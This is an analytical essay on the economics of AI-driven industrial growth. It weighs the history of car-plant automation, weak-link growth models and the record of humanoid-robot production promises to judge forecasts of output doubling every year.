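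AI could probably take over scheduling, programming and much of the engineering, but repairs and deliveries also require physical work. Humanoid robots already do some of the deliveries, and moving and sorting parts are among their first factory jobs. Repair is much less repetitive, so it is probably harder for them.

### How fast has the human share of final assembly fallen?

Car final assembly gives the best evidence of how quickly machines take over difficult physical work. In MacDuffie and Pil's survey, the automated share was 1% in 1989 and 2% in 1993–94. Recent estimates range from 5% to 35%. They are not fully comparable with the survey, but the table shows the pace each would imply over roughly 30 years if they were.

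| Automated share today | Human share today | Yearly fall in the human share since 1993–94 | Time for the human share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.1% | About 670 years |
| 20% | 80% | 0.7% | About 100 years |
| 35% | 65% | 1.4% | About 50 years |

The record doesn't cover the mid-1980s, when GM was building its automated plants, but the share was 1% in 1989, so the record misses little earlier progress.

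A wider measure has changed faster. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that the share of tasks people do in the whole American motor-vehicle industry has shrunk by 2.4% a year since 1987, a rate that halves it every 29 years. This figure includes welding, painting and parts-making, which were easier to automate.

The estimates come from an unusual source, ChatGPT, which listed the tasks each industry needs and then judged, decade by decade, which ones machines did. For American private business, the human share of tasks came out at 67% in 1950, 45% in 1975, 28% in 2000 and 19% in 2023. If it kept falling at its average rate of 1.7% a year, people would still do 5% of tasks around the end of the century.

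A study by the consultancy A.T. Kearney and Drishti, a start-up that promotes technology for assisting line workers, seems to contradict this. It found that people still did 72% of manufacturing tasks in the late 2010s. The figures may differ partly because they count different tasks. Jones and Tonetti include only tasks that production has always required, such as tilling the soil, and count each one equally, so the many tasks that machines took over long ago weigh heavily in their figure. Neither figure means much without its list of tasks, and neither can go straight into a growth calculation.

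### What a fixed workforce allows

Suppose 1,000 people build 100 machines a year, and robots then take over all but 5% of their work. Each machine now needs a twentieth of the human labour, so the same 1,000 people could build 2,000 a year. Building more than that would require more workers or further automation.

If people must do a share *s* of the work and their number is fixed, output can grow by at most a factor of 1/*s*. With 5% of the work left to people, the limit is 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. With 20% left, it is fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. An economy that doubled every year would reach these limits after 4.3 and 2.3 years. If every factory repeated Tesla's first year and output doubled every 18 months, reaching them would take 6.5 and 3.5 years.

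Once output reaches the limit, it can double again only if *s*, people's share, halves. To keep doubling every year, the economy would have to cut that share from 5% to 2.5% in one year and to 1.25% in the next. If the share fell only as fast as in the motor-vehicle industry, the industrial explosion would end after a 20-fold increase in output, and growth would then slow to about 2.4% a year, close to that of an ordinary rich country.

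The rule assumes that people work no faster than before and that extra machine work can't make up for missing human work.

### Is one task in 20 a loose limit?

Binder answers this objection with an example in which one task in 20 still needs people. In it, workers who lose their old tasks can do the remaining ones, which gives production room to grow 20-fold. He thinks that by then "we will probably have worked out how to automate those final tasks".

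The first part is correct arithmetic, but the 5% is only an illustration. If plants kept the last 30% of operators, whose removal Enno de Boer of McKinsey called inherently expensive, output could rise only 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings. The difference matters because Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which a 20-fold limit would allow but a fivefold limit would not.

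The supply of workers may also differ from what he assumes. It could be larger, because AI would free office workers as well as factory workers, or smaller, because people spend more on services provided by other people as they get richer. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of explosive-growth models, gives the example of baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, but customers can afford to have a person do it, and rising incomes elsewhere raise the barista's wage. Factories would have to compete with cafés and care homes for the same workers. Training is a further obstacle, as GM found at Hamtramck.

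The second part of the reply is a forecast. At the pace Binder expects after accounting for delays, production would reach 20 times its present level in roughly eight to ten years. Engineers, or AI systems, would have that long to automate the last 5% of the work. But the human share of final assembly work has fallen by at most a third over decades, and the last tasks would probably be the hardest, since companies tend to automate easier ones first.

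There is good reason to expect automation to proceed faster than in the past. Programmed robots did nearly all the earlier automation, whereas a robot that learns could take over many tasks without a separate engineering project for each.

The other reason is economic. Companies often left final assembly to people because automating it did not pay at the wages of the time. On Bernstein's figures, with free AI engineers, automation would have broken even at a wage of about $114 an hour. Wages could easily rise that far if human work were holding back a much larger economy. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) argues more generally that as long as machines can do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

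However, the higher wage may come late. While the economy is growing towards its limit, workers who have lost other jobs can do the remaining tasks, which keeps wages down. Companies would have the strongest reason to automate these tasks only once workers ran short. Far-sighted companies would start earlier, and governments competing over industrial strength might too. But GM and Tesla also had plenty of money and motivation when their automation efforts failed.

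Binder's reply is therefore a much stronger argument that output could grow several-fold than that it would never stall. The history of final assembly is weak evidence about robots that learn, but it gives no reason to expect the hardest 5% of physical work to be automated within a decade.

### Weak links

Economists have studied the same problem with models in which the limit is less rigid. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, but production needs every task. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". Even if the output of every task but one became infinite, total output would be no larger than the output of the remaining task.

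How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, and the limit is exactly 1/*s*. Between zero and one, every task is still essential, but extra output from other tasks helps a little. Above one, no task is essential.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates how much output could rise if machines did unlimited amounts of every automated task and all workers moved to the remaining tasks. If those remaining tasks are a share *s* of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is *σ* < 1, output rises by a factor of (1/*s*)^(1/(1−*σ*)).

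| Share of tasks left to people | Fixed proportions | Elasticity of 0.3 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4-fold | 7-fold | 16-fold |
| 20% | 5-fold | 10-fold | 25-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 72-fold | 400-fold |

The strictest version of the limit is 1/*s*. If people still do 10% of tasks, that version caps the rise in output at 10-fold, but with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 output could rise 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu define growth as explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year, and a 100-fold rise would qualify if it took less than about 17 years.

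They also describe a case that could prevent explosive growth, in which people keep a quarter of tasks and the elasticity is about one third. Output then rises eightfold, which is less than 30% a year if the rise takes more than eight years. They consider both numbers pessimistic but admit that their argument doesn't rule out people keeping a quarter of tasks. They also warn that assuming unlimited machine work is generous. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

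Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87 between capital and labour, from a review of US studies. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 between tasks, just inside the region that Erdil and Besiroglu think could block large gains. The 0.3 may be compatible with a higher elasticity between capital and labour, because companies in Jones and Tonetti's model can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. This makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than individual tasks are.

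The estimated rise in output also depends on what freed workers do. If people keep 5% of tasks forever and the elasticity is 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise, against 72-fold in the table. The table's figure is 20 times larger because it moves the whole workforce to the remaining tasks, while the formula keeps the output of those tasks unchanged. Binder's reply relies on workers moving in this way, so the table's figure is the fairer comparison with his.

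Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth in a model where automation helps researchers produce ideas, and those ideas make more automation possible. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business, by about 3.6% a year, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. If machines improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, by 9.5% a year, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. Even then, the explosion comes only after the last weak links are gone. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) likewise concludes that large gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

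In the slower simulation, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether people eventually keep 3% of tasks or none. The tasks not yet automated slow growth, even if machines will one day do them all. This weakens a common argument that growth will be fast because full automation is possible in principle.

Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and its results depend on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks machines have taken over. When they halve the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate for private business of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6% a year to 0.1%. Past automation is also weak evidence about a machine that could learn any job.

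This last point is the main objection of Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the talk's fastest scenario, while the blogger expects at least 30% by then. He attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. He expects such robots around 2030 and calculates that Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. Once they arrive, he argues, the elasticity hardly matters, because the remaining weak links would be things such as energy rather than human labour.

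His logic is sound, but the date looks early because current robots are slow and there is little evidence that they can cope with unfamiliar objects. He and Binder both predict fast growth, but he thinks hardware is now the main obstacle and software needs little more than data and computing power, which is the opposite of Binder's view.

### When growth can explode anyway

According to Trammell and Korinek, machines can drive growth by themselves only if they become a gross substitute for labour, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between the two is greater than one. In the simplest case they are perfect substitutes, so the outputs of machines and people add together. Growth then depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year, as in Binder's calculations. Today the elasticity is at most one, so adding machines eventually leaves too few people to work with them.

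They add that this may only need to happen in one part of the economy. If machines can make more machines without people, the stock of machines can grow rapidly even while people remain essential for producing some consumer goods and services. In their example, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of machines. With a capital share of 0.4, consumption would grow at 0.32 a year if the machine stock grew at 0.8 a year. Trammell and Korinek treat a steady labour share in such an economy as a special case, because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods production to be exactly one.

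Only some of the tasks left to people matter for an industrial explosion. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades are caring for a confused dementia patient through the night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last is much like the work of building factories. Binder writes that industrial growth requires automating construction, machining and assembly, and that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to it. If industrial work were automated but those services were not, measures such as GDP would grow much more slowly than physical output, because they include the services.

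The narrower list still includes demanding work, such as installing machines on a new site, running cables through a building that never quite matches its drawings, and finding out why a line has stopped. Jones and Tonetti have good reason to include rewiring on their list. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, shows that labour keeps a lasting share of income if machines can never do some essential physical tasks, but he assumes that such tasks exist and doesn't identify them.

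Trammell and Korinek also describe a milder outcome, in which a scarce input such as land slows growth without capping it. If land accounts for 5% of income, its quantity is fixed, and its elasticity of substitution with other inputs is exactly one, output grows 20 times as fast as technology improves. The same formula would apply to human work that earned a fixed 5% of income. If technology improved by 1.2% a year, the average productivity gain Jones and Tonetti report for American business since 1950, output would grow by 24% a year and double about every three years. Under fixed proportions, the same 5% would stop growth after a 20-fold increase in output. The ceiling therefore depends as much on how well machines can substitute for the missing people as on how many tasks people keep.

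### Could AI-directed workers make up the difference?

If robots never learn the remaining tasks, AI might still raise output by telling people how to do them. Forethought estimates a tenfold gain from this, the first stage of its industrial explosion. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating 90% of the work would also raise output at most tenfold, unless people became more productive at the rest.

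Forethought multiplies three factors (2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who switch to manual jobs) to get 12, which it rounds down to 10. The evidence for the first factor is that labourers in the United States earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and that the best workers within single firms produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.

The middle factor is the least convincing. A firm can be three times as productive as its rivals because it has newer machines or better staff, and AI advice can't supply the machines. The first factor already includes better staff, so multiplying the two may count them twice. Binder's comparison of average and top plants implied a gain of only about 17% from the things AI could fix. Replacing the factor of 3 with 1.17 lowers the total gain to 4.7-fold.

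A production line runs no faster than its slowest machine, so even with faster workers, a tenfold rise in output would require a great deal of new equipment as well as better instructions. That equipment takes time to build, so output would rise gradually.

Jones and Tonetti estimate a far smaller gain in answering a related question. If machines did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which is worth about a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, or 50% at 0.5. Their calculation leaves out the two effects Forethought relies on most, which are AI making manual workers better at their jobs and office workers moving into manual jobs. The true gain is probably well above 18%, but a tenfold increase depends on both effects being large.

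Forethought acknowledges that the speed of this stage would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt, but it doesn't say how long the stage would take. Productivity dipped at American factories that adopted AI, which is discouraging for the early years.

AI direction could nevertheless raise the limit on what robots can add to output. If people had to keep 20% of the work, output could rise fivefold. If there were also twice as many manual workers, each twice as productive, the limit would be 20-fold, the same as in Binder's case where people keep one task in 20. Without the robots, and with the lower estimate of 4.7-fold, physical output would double a little more than twice and then stop growing.

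## How much should past failures count in a forecast?

Reference-class forecasting is a way to predict how a project will go from how similar projects went. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases, uses how often they succeeded or how late they ran as a first estimate, and then adjusts it for the details of the new project. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method because planners who start from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic.

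The method would have worked well for Tesla in 2017. GM, Volkswagen, Fiat, Nissan and Toyota had all tried to automate much of final assembly, then cut back or stopped short. A forecaster who knew only that would have expected Tesla to do the same. But Tesla's engineers had detailed reasons to expect otherwise, such as a car with about 70% fewer assembly steps.

An industrial explosion is harder to classify because nothing like it has happened, so the forecaster has to decide which past cases resemble it. Heavily automated car plants resemble it in what their builders attempted, refineries and chip factories in operating with very few people on the floor, and wartime industries in speed.

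### Car plants that cut back

Counting Tesla, six carmakers tried to automate much of final assembly, and none fully succeeded. A common rule of thumb estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), which is 1/8 here. But the rule assumes the attempts are independent, and all six companies relied on programmed robots. If the six attempts count as a single experiment with that technology, the estimate is 1/3.

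Failures are also easier to find than successes. GM's troubles became a business-school case, but few people write about a welding line that worked. To illustrate the bias with invented numbers, suppose that 40 companies automated heavily and ten failed, and that writers covered eight of the failures but only three of the 30 successes. A forecaster who counted published cases would find a failure rate of 8/11, or 73%, when the true rate was 25%.

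Selection bias makes automation in general look worse than it was, since welding and painting are highly automated on average. It probably doesn't do so for final assembly. If many carmakers had quietly automated final assembly, the industry's average level of automation there would be high, but recent estimates put it between 5% and 35%.

A forecaster who relied on this reference class would expect the first robot-run factories to start late, ramp up slowly and keep most of their assembly workers.

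### Industries that run with few people

Engineers at refineries, chip factories and some machine shops arranged production to avoid the problems that the carmakers failed to solve.

In a refinery or a brewery, the product is mostly liquid or gas. Pumps move it through pipes, so no machine has to find or grip a part. Sensors measure temperature, pressure and flow, and controllers adjust valves to correct many small deviations before they become faults.

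A chip factory handles solid objects, but nearly all of them are alike. The wafers all have the same diameter and travel in standard sealed boxes, which overhead vehicles carry to machines with matching loading ports. The products differ in their patterns and recipes, which are data.

A machining cell is a group of automatic machine tools that cut metal parts. Workers clamp rough blocks to pallets during the day, so each block reaches the tool in a known position. The machines can then work alone overnight, cutting different shapes with different programs, until the pallets run out or a tool breaks.

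| Workplace | How machines get hold of the product | Where the variety is | When one machine stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery or chemical plant | Pipes and pumps | Settings | Tanks keep other units running for a while |
| Chip factory | Standard boxes and loading ports | Patterns and recipes | Similar machines take over much of the work |
| Machining cell | Blocks clamped to pallets | Cutting programs | Other machines carry on |
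| Car final assembly | Many different parts, some of them soft | The parts themselves | The line stops unless it has buffers |
| Building site | Loose materials, in a place that changes daily | The site itself | Other crews can often carry on |

Removing people also gave these industries benefits beyond lower wage costs. People contaminate wafers, many chemical processes are dangerous to stand beside, and an expensive machine tool earns nothing when idle overnight.

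This class has a selection bias too, since choosing industries because they automated guarantees a 100% success rate. The features these industries share are more useful than the success rate, because a forecaster can check whether the industries that would have to grow in an explosion have them. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, metals, chemicals and electricity mostly do. Machinery and construction, which make up over a third of its output, fit much less well. Machine shops can cut parts almost unattended, but assembling a machine is more like assembling a car, and a building site has almost none of these features.

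The best support for Binder's argument that engineers could redesign production around machines comes from this class. The wafer box is one such redesign. But people carried wafers between machines for decades, and fully automatic transport became normal only with the 300-millimetre wafers of the early 2000s. Tesla redesigned the Model 3 around its machines and still missed its schedule. AI engineers might need far less time, but a forecaster who used this class would expect a high maximum output and a start date that depends on how long the redesign takes.

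### Sudden mobilisations

Production doubled every 5 to 16 months in most of the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière collected. They are unsure whether robot production would grow faster or slower than this. Wartime governments could redirect whole industries, but demand for a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour might be far larger than demand for tanks.

Denain and Rivière add that such growth can last for years while the demand is real, and that wartime output fell sharply once that demand ended. No war lasted long enough to test the forecasts. At the wartime rate of 2.8-fold a year, American fighter output would have taken 6.7 years to grow 1,000-fold, but the Second World War lasted six.

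People did the work in all these cases, so the cases are not evidence about whether factories can run without people. They are relevant to how the first large wave of robots might be made. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take about 40,000 people to build factories making ten million humanoids a year, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate of operating staff may be low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in the 70,000 square feet of RoboFab, and the same number of people per square foot in the larger factories would mean a staff of nearly 800,000, though larger plants should need fewer people per robot. Even that is far fewer than the ten million or more workers that a year's output of capable robots might replace, so a lack of assembly workers is unlikely to delay the first wave by much.

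| Reference class | Start | Pace | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car plants that cut back | Months or years late, or never | Slow ramp-up at each new plant | Low, because people keep most assembly work |
| Industries that run with few people | After engineers redesign the product and process | Little direct evidence | High |
| Mobilisations | Soon after demand appears | Doubling every 5 to 16 months in most cases | None while workers and demand last |

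### What the condition includes

Forecasters of an industrial explosion have a strong reply to arguments from history, which is that they only predict output will double about every year if AI can do all human work. The machines at GM and Tesla could barely see and couldn't adapt, so their failures are not evidence about factories run by AI that can do both. The failures do bear on when AI will be able to do all human work and how smoothly the transition will go.

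The reply is sound, but it doesn't make the adjustment any smaller. The chance of yearly doubling by some date is roughly the chance that the condition holds in time, multiplied by the chance that yearly doubling follows if it does. If those chances are, for example, 40% and 50%, the result is 20%. If we halve the 40% because of the history of automation, the result is 10%, the same as if we had halved the 50%.

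How well the reply protects the second number depends on what "all human work" includes. On a narrow reading, it includes only what a person does at a computer. Even if AI could do all of that, yearly doubling would still require robot hands that last, parts that fit, lines that rarely stop and plants that ramp up quickly. Of the eight causes of failure at GM and Tesla, one mainly involved perception and manipulation. Four were engineering problems that such an AI could probably help solve faster, and three concerned organisation and physical supply, where it would help less.

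Read broadly, the condition is that AI-controlled machines already do every physical job as fast and reliably as people, in plants that run around the clock. The conclusion then follows almost by arithmetic, but the condition already includes most of what GM and Tesla failed to do. The Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar complaint about Erdil and Besiroglu's growth models, in which it says explosive growth follows from the assumptions in an "assume a can-opener" fashion, a reference to the joke about a stranded economist who has a tin of food and nothing to open it with.

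The complaint is only partly fair to Binder. He assumes that factories need no workers, but he calculates the growth rate from data on what machines produce and use up, and those data could have given 5% a year instead of 79%. His assumptions of wartime utilisation and quick commissioning are weaker, because Tesla's battery line and GM's Hamtramck plant both fell well short of them. Past failures therefore also bear on his claim about how fast industry would grow if factories needed no workers.

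The Foundation for American Innovation raises another objection that would hold even under full automation. It argues that if owners spent all their income on more machines, production would soon exceed demand and profits would collapse. This is a serious problem for private investors, but it matters less for governments, which bought tanks for years without expecting a profit.

### Had the missing capability arrived before?

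Earlier promoters also believed that technology had just removed the obstacle. GM had programmable robots and computers to coordinate them, and Tesla had machine vision and a team that could write its own software. These advances solved some problems, but others remained. A promoter's claim that robots can now see and adapt is therefore weak evidence by itself, even if sincere, because promoters in 1982 and 2017 had comparable reasons for confidence.

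Such claims sometimes come true late. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In October 2026 Tesla reported that its cars had driven a total of nearly two million miles without supervision, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). The service is years late and tiny compared with the promise, but it exists, so it would also have been wrong to conclude from the missed dates that it never would.

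### Promises about humanoid robots

Forecasters can record today's promises before they know the results, which avoids the bias towards famous failures. The table gives the status of these promises as of early December 2026.

| Promise | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla: 10,000 Optimus robots | 2025 | Missed |
| Tesla: start of production of the third Optimus version | July–August 2026 | Start announced in October; no output figures |
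| UBTech: 10,000 humanoids | 2026 | Plant capacity reached; sales of full-size robots well short after nine months |
| BYD: 20,000 humanoids in its own factories | 2026 | BYD says it set no such target |
| China: more than 100,000 humanoids | 2026 | Very unlikely on the main independent count |
| UBTech: 80% of human productivity | 2027 | Last reported at 30 to 50% |
| Tesla: Optimus deliveries to other companies | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

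According to Jacobs, UBTech delivered 500 humanoids in 2025 and aimed to produce 10,000 in 2026. By July, a company press release (UBTECH, 2026) described the goal as an annual production *capacity* of 10,000. UBTech nominally reached that capacity in September, when it opened its Liuzhou plant.

Sales are further behind. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year, about 20 times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue*, 2026). In the third quarter it shipped about 3,200 humanoids, or 19.8% of the more than 16,000 shipped worldwide, according to the research firm Counterpoint (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026). If the two counts cover the same kinds of robot, UBTech reached about 4,100 in nine months and needs almost 6,000 more in the last three.

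UBTech could still meet its target, but mostly with robots that don't work in factories. Its U1, a lifelike companion and reception robot, has more than 13,000 pre-orders, which the company planned to deliver by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *Ubtech launches million-dollar bionic humanoid robots, 13,000 units reserved*. UBTech has raised its 2026 guidance for the Walker S series, its main factory model, to 5,000. By the widest count, which must include many small robots, it had already sold 16,123 humanoids by June. Whether UBTech keeps its promise therefore depends on which robots one counts. Its joint venture with the supply-chain and property company C&D has a separate goal of 10,000 sales by 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

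The productivity goal is harder to judge. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told the Financial Times that 80% by 2027 was ambitious but not unrealistic. Results differ widely by task. In June, 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) reported that Aitu's garment robot worked at 20 to 30% of a person's efficiency and took ten seconds to lay a piece of cloth on a table. The Chinese company Robotera claimed more than 85% for sorting parcels. Although his company sells humanoids, Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, thought they would need at least ten more years to replace garment workers completely.

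The article also gives a reason to distrust good news from factories. Its reporter found that humanoids at a Zeekr car plant had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers had repeatedly declined visits, usually because their robots were also back in the lab. Reporters are therefore more likely to see robots when the robots are working.

Rumours can also make the industry's record look worse than it is if forecasters count them as broken promises. In June, 李 (2026), in *代号‘尧舜禹’”“年内自用2万台”等消息不实！*, reported that BYD had denied planning to use 20,000 humanoids in its factories within the year and denied that about 150 were already at work. 潮新闻 repeated the 20,000 figure a few days later. BYD does have a humanoid project, and it planned to unveil its first model in early August, according to Gasgoo's *BYD's Humanoid Robot to Debut in August* (2026).

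Musk predicted in January 2025 that Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. A year later he admitted that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*, a self-published column by 尝鲜派 (2026). Tesla then planned to start producing a third version in late July or August 2026. It announced the start of production on 21 October, but 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that it published no figures for output, orders or revenue.

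Tesla's next target dates are no firmer. At its annual meeting, Musk expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). ETV Bharat describes 20,000 robots a week as a goal for the end of 2027, but Lambert reports that Musk said it would take at least a year and possibly longer. Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to generate training data, so many of the early robots may add little to production.

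Tesla took twelve months to reach a Model 3 production rate that it had planned to reach in about six. The 10,000 Optimus robots it planned to build in one year will probably take two or three years. Two projects at one company are weak evidence, but they suggest multiplying such schedules by two to three.

Across the industry, production of humanoid robots has grown about as fast as forecasters expected. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, against about 16,000 made in all of 2025. The third quarter's pace was 64,000 a year. If that pace doubled every nine months, the rate Denain and Rivière assume, it would pass 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, as in their scenario.

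Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and one of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. By Counterpoint's figures, reaching that total would require about 62,000 in the last quarter, four times as many as in the third, so the official figure probably covers more kinds of robot than Counterpoint's does.

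Most of the growth came from robots that guide visitors or serve customers in parks, shops and other public places. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says factory and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. So far, companies' ability to make humanoids has grown much faster than the robots' use in factories.

Company targets are a poor test of forecasting, because companies choose them, reword them and decide what counts as meeting them. Alongside Denain and Rivière's report, Epoch AI released a series of robotics questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus. These will be a fairer test as they come due, because their rules for judging the answer are fixed.

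### Three illustrative adjustments

Suppose a forecaster expects AI will be able to run factories without people three years from now, and that output will double every year after that. Each case below changes the start date, the average delay before a new machine becomes productive, and the share of work left to people. The values are illustrative and correspond to parts of the record, but they are not estimates from data.

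In the light case, the wait for the start is a third longer than expected. Factories take eight months to build and then ramp up like an established carmaker's, for an average delay of six months, and people keep 1% of the work. In the middle case, the wait doubles, as it did for the Model 3. The average delay is a year, and people keep 5% of the work, the figure in Binder's illustration. In the heavy case, the wait triples. Each factory takes two years to build and then roughly repeats Tesla's first year, for an average delay of about two years. People keep 20% of the work, roughly the share left when a plant loses almost all its operators but none of its support staff.

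The doubling times come from the same delay equation as before, with growth of 0.693 a year (yearly doubling) instead of 0.8. The limit on output is again one divided by the share of work left to people. The table ignores ordinary economic growth before the start.

| | Original forecast | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On time | 1 year late | 3 years late | 6 years late |
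| Average delay | None | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Doubling time | 12 months | 16 months | 19 months | 24 months |
| Work left to people | None | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Limit on output | None | 100-fold | 20-fold | 5-fold |
| Output 5 years after the expected start | 32-fold | 8-fold | 2.4-fold | No change |
| Output 10 years after the expected start | 1,024-fold | 100-fold | 20-fold | 4-fold |

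Even in the heavy case, output doubles every two years once growth begins, far faster than any national economy has grown for long. But growth stops after a fivefold rise unless machines take over more of the remaining work.

The extra wait shouldn't be added to a start date that already allows for setbacks, because that would count them twice. All three cases assume that the condition eventually comes true, which it may not. They may also be too slow, because they leave out any speed-up from better technology and hold the human share fixed, while AI would probably keep reducing it.

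Changing one assumption at a time, with the values from the middle case, shows which of them matters most.

| Change to the original forecast | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Start 3 years late | 4-fold | 128-fold |
| Average delay of 1 year | 9-fold | 85-fold |
| 5% of work left to people | 20-fold | 20-fold |
| All of these | 2.4-fold | 20-fold |

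Someone who accepts the conditional reply in full would change only the start date, and would still expect 128-fold growth after ten years. That is an eighth of the original forecast, but still very large. The start date matters most for a five-year forecast, so evidence about missed schedules deserves the most weight there. Over ten years, the work left to people matters most, and neither Tesla's delays nor this year's robot shipments are much help in estimating it.
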